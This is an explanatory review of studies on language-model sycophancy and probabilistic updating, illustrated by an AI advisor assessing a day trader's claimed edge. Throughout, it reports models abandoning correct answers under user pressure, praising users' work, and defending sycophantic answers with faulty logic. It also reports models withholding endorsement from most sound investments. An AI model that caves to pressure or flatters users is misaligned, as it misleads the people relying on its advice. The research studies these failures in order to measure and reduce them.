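One experiment measured how often two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra) and two Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) switched from a correct answer to a wrong one that the prompt supported. It used multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects, and kept the ones that a model answered correctly. The prompt then included a sentence backing the wrong option that another model had picked as most plausible. Sometimes the sentence gave the user's own view, such as "I believe the answer is C". In other versions it credited the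 same answer to a friend, a professor, a textbook, several independent experts or a lookup tool that the model itself called.

The models changed their answers in response to every kind of source. The user's view moved them somewhat more than a friend's did, but far less than a claim from an apparently credible source. When the user backed one wrong option and a more credible source backed another, models that changed their answer switched to the source's option more often than the user's, in many cases by a large margin.

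Models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record. The sentence said that the source was right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. If a question has ten options and a source's errors fall evenly on the nine wrong ones, the strength of its word for one option over another is:

likelihood ratio = 9 × accuracy / (1 − accuracy)

This gives 2.25, 9 and 81 for the three levels of accuracy. If a model considers its own answer 30 times as likely as the suggested one, it should keep its answer when the source is right half the time and switch when the source is right 90% of the time. (When real sources are wrong, they more often pick plausible options, which lowers these ratios.) Many of the switches in this experiment were therefore probably reasonable, even though every switch led to a wrong answer.

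Models seem to take a claim's stated source at face value, which is a weakness. When a user merely reported that a tool had returned an answer, most models followed it nearly as often as when they called the tool themselves. Similarly, anyone can type "a professor says" in a prompt. A trader who writes "a fund manager told me I have real talent" may get much of a fund manager's influence over the model without any proof that the manager exists. The advisor should first ask how likely it is that the trader reported the remark accurately, and then how much the manager could know about the trader's work.

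### Varying who sees the answer

A model might follow a user's belief to please the user, but follow textbooks for some better reason. To test this, Shapira and colleagues told models in one condition that the user would see their answer and might reply, and in the other that only an independent grader would see it. In both conditions, they told models that the score depended solely on factual correctness.

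The user's wrong belief had about the same effect in both conditions. This would mean little if the models had ignored the instructions, so the experimenters also had them choose between two options. One earned points only if the user received the response, and the other earned a fixed number of points either way. The better choice depended on the audience only in some versions, which tested whether the models used that information when it mattered.

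The result is evidence against the idea that models work out what the current user wants to hear, but approval could still be the original cause. Training on human ratings could have given models a general habit of overweighting what users say, and that habit would persist when no one is observing them.

Another of their results fits the approval explanation better. In tests of two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the user sometimes expressed only a wish, such as "I'd be pleased if you said C". Llama then gave up a correct answer 58% of the time and Qwen 74% of the time. When the user stated a belief or doubt instead, Qwen's rate was lower, at 51%. The comparison isn't clean, because a small model might read one of the phrasings, "please let it be C", as an instruction. Still, updating on evidence can't easily explain the result, since a wish isn't evidence about which answer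 is true.

### Models that resist users also resist good sources

If sycophancy is part of a general tendency to update on new information, a model that seems admirably independent may simply be hard to persuade. Shapira and colleagues compared how often models adopted a position from the user with how often they adopted one from a trustworthy source. Half of the questions were ones the model had initially got wrong, each paired with a suggestion of the correct answer.

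| Model | Adopted the user's answer | Adopted a credible source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Half of the suggestions were correct, so a model that accepted all the correct ones and no others would accept 50%. Opus 5 must therefore have rejected many useful corrections, although it would look much better than Sonnet 5 on a standard test of sycophancy. Replacing the user with a credible source multiplied the odds of adoption by about 14 for Sonnet 5 and by only 1.4 for Opus 5. An advisor like Sonnet 5 might accept the trader's conviction too readily, while one like Opus 5 might give a verified record little more weight than the conviction.

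The two models may differ in how sure they are of their answers, and a model with good reason to be sure should be harder to sway. To account for this, the experimenters also tested each model under different instructions. They added system prompts that warned against agreeing too much with the user but didn't mention other sources. The models then followed both users and credible sources less often, and the two drops were strongly correlated (0.87 among the four large models).

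### Removing the weights behind sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues next looked for a shared mechanism inside Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns a prompt into a response. For each weight *w*, they estimated how much less likely a given response would become if they set that weight to zero:

predicted change in loss ≈ −*w* × ∂*ℓ*/∂*w*

The loss, *ℓ*, is higher when the model finds the response less likely. The researchers averaged this quantity over 512 sycophantic responses to find weights that supported sycophancy. They repeated the calculation on ordinary questions and instructions so they could spare the weights that mattered most for those. They then set 1,000 of the remaining weights to zero, out of billions in each model.

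With the usual test prompts, Llama yielded to users 38% of the time, down from 57%, and Qwen 29% of the time, down from 51%. Both models also yielded less on new questions and under other kinds of pressure. They did about as well as before on most tests of reading, knowledge and programming. Zeroing 1,000 random weights of similar size changed almost nothing.

But the models also responded less to reliable sources, even though no examples of sources were used to choose the weights. The next table shows how far a claim moved the model toward the suggested answer, as a change in log odds (the natural logarithm of the odds).

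| Claim in the prompt | Llama, before → after | Qwen, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| User suggests a wrong answer | 5.6 → 3.6 | 16.4 → 9.4 |
| Reliable source suggests a wrong answer | 6.5 → 3.9 | 25.0 → 15.9 |
| Reliable source corrects the model's mistake | 6.1 → 2.9 | 24.9 → 18.7 |

In Llama, the intervention reduced the effect of useful corrections by 53% and sycophancy by 35%. In Qwen, it reduced the effect of useful corrections by 25% and sycophancy by 42%. The side effect on corrections is large in both models, but its size varies enough that a more selective intervention might be possible.

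As a further check, the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources. About a third of the 1,000 weights matched the original set. By comparison, the overlap was 70–85% when they repeated the original selection with different examples, and about 1% when they selected for plain factual recall. So the response to reliable sources shares some weights with the original behaviour, and each also seems to have some of its own.

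The intervention had no consistent effect on flattery about users' work or on validation of their personal choices. An advisor that no longer agrees with the trader about how likely the trader is to have an edge could still praise their discipline or endorse their plan to resign.

### Opposing advice and the model's own earlier answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured how far advice should move a model, using older models, mainly Google's Gemma 3 12B. They asked the model which of two latitudes belonged to a given city and recorded the probability it assigned to its choice. The model then received advice attributed to another language model, along with that adviser's accuracy, and answered again.

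By Bayes' rule, a model that is 80% confident in its answer should fall to 63% if a 70% accurate adviser disagrees and rise to 90% if the adviser agrees.

On average, Gemma reacted to opposing advice 2.58 times as strongly as it should have, and to supporting advice 1.095 times as strongly. Overreacting to opposing advice by that much would lower the model's confidence in this example from 80% to about 37%, so it would switch to the other answer when it should have kept its own. When the adviser was right only half the time, which is no better than a coin toss, Gemma usually switched if its initial confidence was below 77%. For advisers with 60% and 70% accuracy, the thresholds were 92% and 96%. An ideal reasoner's thresholds for the three advisers would be 50%, 60% and 70%.

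In those trials the experimenters hid Gemma's first answer from it. Opposing advice changed its choice 85% of the time when the answer was hidden and 39% of the time when it was visible. When Gemma saw its earlier answer and received no advice, its confidence was 21 percentage points too high. The effect disappeared when the prompt said that the visible answer came from a different model, which suggests that Gemma favored the answer because it was its own and was not just copying text from the prompt.

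Kumaran and colleagues argue that sycophancy can't fully explain this pattern, because a sycophantic model should give too much weight to agreement as well as disagreement. They propose two separate biases, one toward the model's own earlier answer and one toward anything that contradicts it. Both are active in an ordinary conversation, where the model can see its earlier answer. In Gemma, the two biases nearly cancelled out. When it received opposing advice, Gemma was on average about 9 points overconfident if its earlier answer was visible and 30 points underconfident if the answer was hidden.

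Two errors that cancel on average can still produce bad advice in particular cases, and the order of a conversation may affect the advice more than it should. An advisor that has already told the trader "you probably have no edge" might defend that statement against good new evidence, such as nine more years of audited returns. If the trader opens a new conversation with the same evidence, the advisor has no earlier statement to defend and may give the evidence too much weight. These results come from two-option questions and models from 2024 and 2025, so the sizes of the errors may not apply to current advisors.

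### Measuring sycophancy without a right answer

Most tests of sycophancy need a question with a known answer, and nobody knows for certain whether this trader has an edge. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. The model gives a prior for the claim, the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, the probability of the evidence if it is false, and a posterior. The test compares that posterior with the one Bayes' rule gives from the first three answers.

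Suppose an advisor gives the trader a 2% chance of having an edge before hearing about the year. It says that 34% of traders with an edge and 18% of traders without one would beat the index by at least 18 points. These answers imply a posterior of 3.7%. If the advisor says 5% when asked directly, it has overreacted by 1.3 points by its own estimates.

The same question then goes to the model in three versions. One contains only the evidence, another adds that a named third party believes the claim, and the last says "I believe" it. Say the advisor answers 5%, 6% and 10%. Atwell and colleagues calculate two measures from such answers:

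- The first is the change in log odds between versions. Going from 6% to 10% multiplies the odds by 1.74, a change of 0.55, and this is the extra effect of the belief being the user's. The third party serves as a control, since anybody's opinion might be evidence.
- The second is the change in Bayesian error, meaning the typical distance between the stated and implied posteriors. Here the error grows from 1.3 points with no opinion to 6.3 points with the user's.

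They applied the method to predicting how conversations would end and judging whether actions were moral and whether behaviour was acceptable in a given country. Presenting the belief as the user's own multiplied the odds by about 3.2 in Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest of the six models in the main results, and by 1.9 in the 3B version. In GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the factor was below 1.1. A third party's opinion had a much larger effect on GPT-4o mini, with a factor of about 1.4, which fits the finding that models follow claims from many sources.

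A factor of 1.1 would raise the advisor's estimate for the trader from 3.7% to about 4%, which hardly matters. The models' general inconsistency was a much bigger problem. Before anyone expressed an opinion, their stated posteriors typically differed from the implied ones by 20 to 45 percentage points, depending on the model.

Sycophancy sometimes brought answers closer to the implied posterior. When a model had reacted too little to the evidence, the user's belief happened to push its answer in the right direction. When it had reacted too much, the push necessarily made the answer worse. An advisor can therefore reach a sensible estimate by giving too little weight to the trader's record and too much to the trader's confidence.

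Both measures depend on debatable assumptions. The control treats a user and a stranger as equally well informed, but a trader knows things about their own trading that a stranger doesn't and has more reason to be biased. The implied posterior leaves out the opinion, so even a justified response to the opinion can count as an error. A model can also be consistent but wrong. An advisor that starts with a mistaken 30% prior for every day trader and updates it correctly would pass.

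### Calibration and Bayesian fine-tuning

Atwell and colleagues tried two kinds of remedy. Calibration corrects the model's numbers after it has produced them. They first fitted a curve that converted the model's stated priors into the frequencies actually observed. Then they adjusted each stated posterior to match:

calibrated posterior odds = stated posterior odds × (calibrated prior odds / stated prior odds)

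An advisor that gives a prior of 10% and a posterior of 20% is treating the evidence as having a likelihood ratio of 2.25. Correcting the prior to 2% and keeping that ratio gives a posterior of 4.4%. Across the models, this procedure reduced Bayesian error, while correcting the prior without recalculating the posterior increased it.

Calibration doesn't reduce sycophancy, however. It multiplies the odds by the same factor whether or not the user has expressed a belief, so the log-odds gap between the two answers stays the same. The measured scores confirm this, with the user's extra effect in Llama 3.2 3B at 0.62 before calibration and 0.61 after.

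The other remedy was to train the model to be consistent. For BayesSFT, the researchers selected the 600 answers in which a model's posterior came closest to the implied one, and trained the model to give those answers in all three versions of the question. BayesDPO trained the model to prefer the more consistent of two candidate posteriors. Neither method needs a human to identify the right answer. The researchers tested both on Llama 3.2 1B.

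| Effect on log odds | Original | BayesSFT | BayesDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third party's belief | −0.04 | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| Extra effect of the user's belief | 1.16 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Total | 1.16 | 0.78 | 0.70 |

Both methods significantly reduced Bayesian error and greatly reduced the extra influence an opinion had when it came from the user. But third parties' opinions influenced the trained models much more than before, so the total effect of an opinion fell by only about a third. When the researchers instead asked the model each question five times, BayesSFT increased the total effect from 0.51 to 0.77, while BayesDPO reduced it to 0.34. BayesDPO seems better, though one very small model is too little evidence for a firm conclusion.

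### What happens when training suppresses agreement

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested what else changes when a model is trained to stand firm against user pushback. They tested four small open models on common misconceptions, obscure facts, fact-checking and algebra. When a model answered correctly, the user named a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?" When it answered wrongly, it received a note with relevant evidence, such as a Wikipedia passage. In another version, the user presented the same note as their own claim.

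| Model | Gave up a correct answer under pressure | Corrected a mistake after a reference note | Corrected it after the same note as the user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 61% | 54% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74% | 64% | 56% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 50% | 60% | 45% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17% | 54% | 40% |

Before any training, all four models gave the same evidence less weight when it came from the user. Discounting an unverified claim is reasonable, but the two Llama models abandoned correct answers for no reason at all more often than they corrected mistakes when given one. A model like this might accept the trader's conviction and doubt the trader's figures. (Arnold and colleagues' urn experiments showed a more extreme discount, with some models discarding a participant's report entirely.)

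Ma and colleagues then trained each model on pairs of answers in which the preferred one resisted pressure. After this training, Llama 3.1 8B gave up correct answers on the fact-checking questions 33 percentage points less often, but it also corrected its mistakes 49 to 54 points less often. Training it to accept evidence instead raised corrections on the algebra questions by 15 points, but also raised yielding to pressure by 12 points. Qwen3 already resisted pressure well, and training it to resist pressure made it yield more often on all four sets of questions.

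Training a model to yield less and to correct its mistakes at the same time worked better than training it on either goal alone. In 9 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, the model improved on both. On obscure facts, Llama 3.1 8B's rate of yielding fell by 47 points, and its rate of correcting its mistakes rose by 14 to 20 points. So the trade-off is common but can be avoided. Like Shapira and colleagues, Ma and colleagues found that the two behaviours rely on overlapping parts of the model, which helps explain why training aimed at only one so often affects the other.

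System prompts are an easier remedy, but their results are uneven. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, a short reminder to avoid being "overly agreeable" reduced how often Llama 3.1 8B yielded to the user from 57% to 22%. But the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also fell from 57% to 36%, even though those questions contained no user opinion. The reminder barely affected Qwen2.5 7B, whose rate of yielding went from 51% to 48%.

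Both models did poorly when the user phrased an assertion as an argument, for example by saying that an option "follows from the key fact in the question" without naming the fact. Qwen switched away from a correct answer 72% of the time when the user offered such a reason, compared with 38% when the user pushed back without one. The reminder reduced the 72% only to 70%. A trader who says "my results follow from how I read the market" likewise hasn't explained how they read it, and the advisor should ask.

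Feng, Chen and colleagues found in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* that longer reasoning before answering generally made models' final decisions less sycophantic. In some cases, though, models still gave the sycophantic answer and justified it with faulty logic. A user would find that harder to spot than plain agreement, because the answer comes with an argument.

### Selective updating

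*SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) uses 600 multiple-choice questions to test seven widely used assistants under three kinds of pressure: doubt, an appeal to authority and an explicit wrong suggestion. It also measures correction selectivity, Sinha's term for the ability to accept correct suggestions while resisting incorrect ones. The assistants varied substantially, and a willingness to change answers did not by itself make them selective.

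A model's accuracy after users challenge its answers depends on how selectively it accepts corrections, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose users challenge 100 answers, of which 70 were right and 30 wrong, and always suggest the correct answer when the model was wrong. A model that accepts 90% of good corrections and 80% of bad ones ends up with 41 right answers, fewer than the 70 it would have kept by rejecting every correction. A model that accepts only 60% of good corrections but just 10% of bad ones does best, with 81.

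The trader needs a model that changes its estimate by the right amount, and a multiple-choice test can't measure that. A developer could test it by giving an advisor several versions of the trader's case. If the trader adds only "I'm sure I have an edge", the estimate should stay within a percentage point or two of the original 2%. The single good year should raise it to about 2.7%, and ten audited years with the same average lead should raise it to about 34%. An advisor fails the test if it ignores the evidence and stays near 2% in every version, or if it jumps to 34% just because the trader is sure.

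## How language models use counts, base rates and track records

An advisor that uses only the trader's average lead will respond the same way to one year of results as to ten. To tell them apart, a model has to account for both the average and the amount of evidence behind it.

### Two beliefs with the same prediction

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested this with coin tosses. If an observer starts out thinking that every possible bias is equally likely, and then sees *k* heads in *n* tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). One head in 2 tosses and 20 heads in 40 both give 50%. But another head raises the first estimate to 60% and the second only to 51%. Li and colleagues call the current prediction the content of a belief. Its evidence weight is the number of new observations it is worth, which for an ideal observer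 is the number already seen. (Griffin and Tversky drew a similar line between strength and weight in human judgment.)

An answer shows only the content, so the researchers measured the weight by adding new tosses and seeing how far the answer moved. They gave a model records with different shares of heads, *π*, added *m* new tosses with a share of heads *κ*, and fitted a line to the new estimates:

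new estimate = *c* + *aπ* + *Sκ*

evidence weight = *m* × *a*/*S*

Here *a* is how strongly the old record still affects the answer, and *S* is how strongly the new tosses do. For an ideal observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, *a* is 64/82 and *S* is 16/82, so the old record has a weight of 64. If a model's answer depended equally on both, the 64 old tosses would count as only 16.

The main tests used nine publicly downloadable models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. Some prompts listed the 64 tosses in order, and others gave only the totals. The models had to answer without reasoning first. One question was how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses, and another was the probability of heads on the next toss. An ideal observer would give the tosses a weight of 64 in every case. The table shows four of the nine models.

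| Model | Listed, next 100 tosses | Summarized, next 100 tosses | Listed, next toss | Summarized, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The nine models gave 64 tosses the weight that 20 to 53 should have when the tosses were listed, and the weight that 9 to 151 should have when they were summarized. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. Because the error can go in either direction, a developer can't fix it by multiplying by a constant. In the three smallest models, raising the stated total from 8 to 64 should have made the weight eight times as large, but changed it by a factor of only 0.7 to 3.5.

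Li and colleagues propose that the models keep no count of their evidence and instead work out an estimate from the text each time. A model that reads "40 heads in 64 tosses" can use the proportion but lose the number of tosses. If so, writing the counts down should help, and it did. When three of the models reasoned before answering, they wrote out the old totals, added the new tosses and based their answers on the updated totals. They then gave the 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 tosses, whether the prompt had listed or summarized them.

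The answer followed the written total even when the model had miscounted. Three models of 27 to 32 billion parameters correctly counted the heads in a list of 64 tosses only 5–13% of the time.

Some current commercial models do much better. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both the summary and the full list a weight near 64, although Opus 5.5 always reasons first. GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 55–73% of the weight it gave the full list.

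### Pasting a trade log

Suppose the trader tells the advisor that 40 of their last 64 trades made money. If trades were like coin tosses, the chance that the next one makes money would be 41/66, or about 62%. If the trader then reports 16 more trades, of which only 4 made money, the estimate should fall to 55%. Two other advisors might also start at 62% but give the first 64 trades the weight of only 9 trades, or of 151. After the same 16 trades, the one using 9 would drop to 39%, and the one using 151 would drop only to 59%.

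The trader should paste the whole log because it contains facts that the summary leaves out, such as the size of each gain and loss. Forty small gains and 24 large losses can add up to a loss. Since the models usually gave a list too little weight, the advisor should calculate the totals with a program and write them in its reply before making an estimate. To judge whether the trader has an edge, the advisor also needs the average lead, the tracking error and the number of years. As with overlapping accounts, 64 trades in similar shares may count as far fewer than 64 coin tosses.

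A user who says only "I win 62% of my trades" gives no count. Li and colleagues tested a similar case in which a source reported the probability of heads. When they asked six models about the next 100 tosses, one did not revise the reported figure after sixteen new tosses, and the other five gave it the weight of 11 to 288 tosses. The advisor should ask how many trades the percentage covers, because otherwise it will in effect assume a number.

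The problem can also arise between conversations, because some assistants store a short summary of what a user has told them. If the summary records "beats the index by 18 points a year" but omits that this was over one year, the assistant cannot recover the weight in a later conversation. Li and colleagues recommend that summaries preserve the weight along with the prediction. They add that storing the count helps only if the model calculates with it.

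A coin is about the easiest case, because the tosses are independent and only one quantity is unknown. Mistakes there are a serious warning, but success is only weak evidence that a model will handle harder cases. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked models to estimate the probability of an outcome from a table of past cases, each described by up to five yes-or-no features. With one feature or none, GPT-5.5 and several other leading models made no errors when they reasoned before answering. With five features, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made errors, mostly in the probability rather than in the decision based on it. They may have erred partly because they assumed a different rule connecting the features to the outcome. The trader's case has more than five relevant features, and nobody knows the rule.

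### Stated base rates

Researchers were giving ChatGPT structured Bayesian problems by 2023. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) found that current models easily solve such problems in newly written scenarios. In half of the scenarios, a test detects 90% of true cases and gives a false alarm in 10% of the others, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 9. Jhang set the base rate at 1%, 10% or 30%, so the correct answers are 8%, 50% and 79%.

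Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 9 each time, which adds a constant amount to the log odds. Plotting the log odds of the answer against the log odds of the base rate should therefore give a slope of 1. Ignoring the base rate, as people often do, gives a slope of 0. A model that always doubled the correct odds would also have a slope of 1, so the size of the errors matters too. In all six setups tested, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the small Qwen3 8B, slopes were close to 1 and errors were small.

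Jhang also asked the models for five estimates with weights and averaged them. This increased the average error by about 1 percentage point in Sonnet 5.5 and 0.6 in Qwen3, and reduced it slightly in GPT-6.1 Sol. A follow-up put similar problems into stories and used older or smaller models without reasoning. GPT-4o mini missed the correct probability by 11 points on average, and Qwen3 8B by 30. Explicitly telling GPT-4o mini to work out the updated probability reduced its error to about 6 points. These figures are rough because each condition had only four problems, but the gap between tables and stories is large.

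All these problems provide the likelihood ratio or the numbers needed to calculate it. An advisor usually has to judge how informative the user's evidence is, and Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested models on a task closer to this. Six open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters judged whether a human or an AI had written each of several hundred German texts. The prompt stated what share of the texts came from an AI. Raising this share from 20% to 80% changes the prior odds of AI authorship from 1/4 to 4, so it should multiply a model's odds by 16 for every text, regardless of how the model judges the text itself.

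Laubrock compared each model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a program trained to predict text into an assistant. Before post-training, the models responded too little. Their odds rose by a factor of only about 1.2 to 4, which is 6–51% of the correct shift on the log-odds scale. After post-training, five of the six responded too much, with shifts 1.3 to 3.9 times the correct size on the same scale. The largest shift would multiply the odds by more than 50,000. The sixth model, OLMo 3 Think, hardly changed and still responded too little.

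These figures are calculated from the probabilities the models gave to "AI" and "human" as a one-word answer. Post-training made those probabilities more extreme in general, which enlarged the figures. Relative to how much the models' odds varied between texts, the effect of the base rate still grew in five of the six models, but by much less. The shift in Gemma 3 4B after post-training was also about half as large when the prompt named the share of human texts first, though it was still twice the correct size.

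If an advisor overreacted as much as the most extreme of these models, changing the stated share of traders with an edge from 1% to 2% would multiply its odds by about 15, when it should roughly double them. The models were small and answered without reasoning first, so a current advisor may do much better. Jhang's results suggest a precaution the advisor can take, which is to write down the base rate and its own estimate of the likelihood ratio, then multiply. Current models are good at the multiplication, and the user can see and dispute both inputs.

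### A track record in another domain

A long, accurate record may still concern a different question from the one the user is asking. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) uses a story about a fictional river village to test how far models extend a record. Two villagers forecast each week whether the river will be high or low. Over 20 logged weeks, one was right 18 times and the other 10 times, which is no better than guessing. One of them then endorses an explanation for another event in the village, such as a summer fever that might come from the goat pens or from spirits of the burial ground. The story never reveals the true cause.

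Six models rated how likely each explanation was, from 0 to 100. The table shows how much higher the rating was when the better forecaster endorsed the claim than when the worse one did. In the last two columns, the prompt described the model as having always lived in this village, where people believe spirits exist.

| Model | New river forecast | Natural cause | Spiritual cause | Natural cause, spirits assumed | Spiritual cause, spirits assumed |
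|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38 | 23 | 0 | 27 | 6 |
| GPT-5 | 19 | 20 | 4 | 26 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29 | 30 | 6 | 13 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41 | 18 | 2 | 15 | 18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16 | 3 | 0 | −1 | 4 |

All six models used the log to judge new forecasts. Five of them also gave the better forecaster more credit on natural causes, but almost none on spiritual ones.

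A sound prior could explain part of this. Without an endorsement, the models gave spiritual explanations a probability of only 0–7% on average, which seems reasonable or even generous. If the true prior is one in a thousand, an endorsement with a likelihood ratio of 9 raises it only to about 0.9%, so the rating should hardly change. But the same endorsement should raise a claim that starts at 5%, as Sonnet 4.5's spiritual claims did on average, to 32%. Sonnet's ratings did not change, so it must also have treated the record as irrelevant to spiritual claims.

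The version where spirits exist separates the two explanations better, because spiritual claims there started at 26–63%. Qwen then gave the record about as much weight for spiritual causes as for natural ones, which suggests that its low starting point had been the obstacle. A large gap remained in Haiku, Sonnet and GPT-5, which is harder to defend as a sound prior. Predicting the river isn't direct evidence about goat pens either, and whatever carries over, such as careful observation, should presumably help with spirits in a village that has them. One defence is that forecasting something visible shows little about knowledge of the invisible, and Sonnet's answers partly fit this. The record's effect on spiritual claims was 14 points when the better forecaster credited a river spirit for the forecasts, compared with 3 when they credited a marked post in the water.

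The task has no correct answer, so Guan treats the gap as a measure of how far models generalize from a track record. The models may also have been role-playing a villager, and most answered each of these prompts only once.

In the ordinary version, the better forecaster was 5 to 18 points less persuasive, even about natural causes, when they credited a spirit, although the log was the same. This is partly reasonable, because someone who misunderstands their own success may be a poor guide to other causes. But the record should still count. If the trader had ten audited years with an average lead of 18 points and credited astrology, those years would still be evidence of an edge. They would be very little evidence for astrology, because a trader who reads the market well but is wrong about how they do it would have the same record.

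Using an invented village keeps a model's existing knowledge of the people involved out of the experiment, but it also removes most of what a real advisor would use. An experiment with eight pairs of explanations and a numerical scale can't show how a model would treat a trader over a long conversation. It does suggest asking exactly what a track record covers. Good results in semiconductor shares are some evidence of how the trader's next semiconductor trade will go, weaker evidence for currency trades, and almost no evidence of how well the trader would cope without a salary.

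### Training a model to imitate a Bayesian reasoner

Developers can also train a model to update correctly. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) does this with a flight recommendation task. In each of five rounds, the model picks one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It is then told which one the user preferred. Each simulated user has one of 624 possible sets of preferences and never states it, so the model has to infer it from the user's choices.

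A simple program can solve this task exactly. It treats all 624 sets as equally likely at first, updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule after each choice, and uses them to recommend a flight. It was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five, compared with 33% for random guessing. Gemma 2 9B, an open model, was right 37% of the time after both one round and five. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* reports that untrained models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. They resemble an advisor that repeats what is true of most traders, however much evidence the user supplies.

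The researchers then trained three small models to imitate the program's recommendations, including its many wrong guesses in the early rounds. For comparison, they trained other copies on the flights that users actually preferred. The table shows how often Gemma was right in the final round.

| Task | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the program's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
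| Flights | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Web shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% |

The other two models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, showed the same order on every task. Training on the program's imperfect guesses worked better than training on correct answers, probably because the correct answer in the first round depends on preferences nobody could know yet. The program's guess depends only on the evidence so far, so a model that imitates it learns what that evidence supports.

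The models were trained only on flights, so their gains on hotels and shopping show that what they learned transferred to other tasks. The shopping task used real product descriptions, for which an exact Bayesian program would be hard to write. Results with 500 human users were more mixed. The trained models improved from round to round and the untrained ones did not, but the untrained ones started well because people mostly like cheap flights. People also chose inconsistently, which limited how well any method could do.

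*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the trained Gemma models had learned to update or only to imitate the results. The version trained on guesses agreed with the Bayesian program 84% of the time, and the version trained on correct answers 69%. The researchers read each model's estimate of the user's preferences from its internal activity and calculated the best flight from it. This raised agreement by only 2 points for the first version but by 9 for the second, which had evidently learned information about the user that it didn't use in its recommendations. They also replaced part of the internal activity with a pattern representing a different preference. The first version's recommendations usually changed when the new preference implied they should, while the second did little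 better than chance. Training on guesses therefore taught Gemma at least part of the reasoning as well as the answers.

Nobody has yet shown that this works for advice like the trader's. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether it would benefit larger models or models that reason in words. A better estimate may not lead to a better recommendation, since Sun and colleagues found that training a model only on its probabilities did not necessarily improve its decisions.

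A developer could build the equivalent task by simulating traders whose true edges are known and training the advisor on the Bayesian estimate after each year. The simulation would need a realistic share of skilled traders. Qiu and colleagues found that the program's starting assumptions made little difference in the flight task, probably because each choice gives so much information about the user, but a year of trading gives far less. If 20% of the simulated traders had a 10-point edge, the correct probability that a trader with a year like the user's had that edge would be about 26%, and an advisor that learned this would be far too encouraging to real traders.

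## From the estimate to the advice

An advisor that correctly puts the trader's chance of having an edge at about 3% can still give bad advice. It may soften the figure because the trader sounds excited, or hedge so much that the trader learns nothing from it. What the trader should do also depends on what they stand to gain or lose.

### Users who arrive convinced

*Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) tested whether an investor's enthusiasm weakens a model's warnings. Seven language models advised investors in 3,360 conversations about twelve investments, ranging from an S&P 500 index fund to outright frauds. In half the conversations the investor asked for an honest assessment, and in the other half the investor made clear that they were already keen. For comparison, 1,201 people without professional training played the adviser.

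Investors' enthusiasm barely affected the models' warnings about frauds. On a scale from 0 to 5, the warnings averaged 4.57 for neutral investors and 4.64 for keen ones. The models and the people differed much more in what they endorsed.

| Investment | Endorsed by models | Endorsed by people |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, such as an index fund | 44% | 78% |
| Medium risk, such as peer-to-peer lending | 0.5% | 41% |
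| Fraudulent | 0% | 13–14% |

No model endorsed a fraud at the first consultation, so an endorsement was good evidence that an investment was genuine. A missing endorsement was much weaker evidence of fraud, because the models also withheld endorsement from 56% of sound investments. That gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.8 in favour of fraud, compared with about 4 for people. An investor would have learned more from the models' warnings, which were strong for frauds and almost absent for sound investments.

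The investor then pushed back, for example by claiming to have done research or by saying that other people had made money. Models switched to endorsing a fraud in only 9 of 3,350 observations, but some of them toned down their warnings. GPT-4o mini's fell by 2.3 points on average, while those of Claude and Gemini became slightly stronger. Between 16% and 26% of people reported dropping their warnings, compared with 0–8% of models. (A language model that read the people's written answers put their rate lower, at 4–12% when the investor had been keen from the start.)

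These results are encouraging about fraud, but the trader's case is different. The frauds had signs a model could recognize, such as mathematically impossible returns, and the models warned less when the returns were merely implausible. The trader's return is real and quite possible, so there is no fraud to expose, and the right answer is a probability. The medium-risk row may be more relevant. A model that endorses almost nothing risky might also refuse to endorse a small trial that the trader can easily afford.

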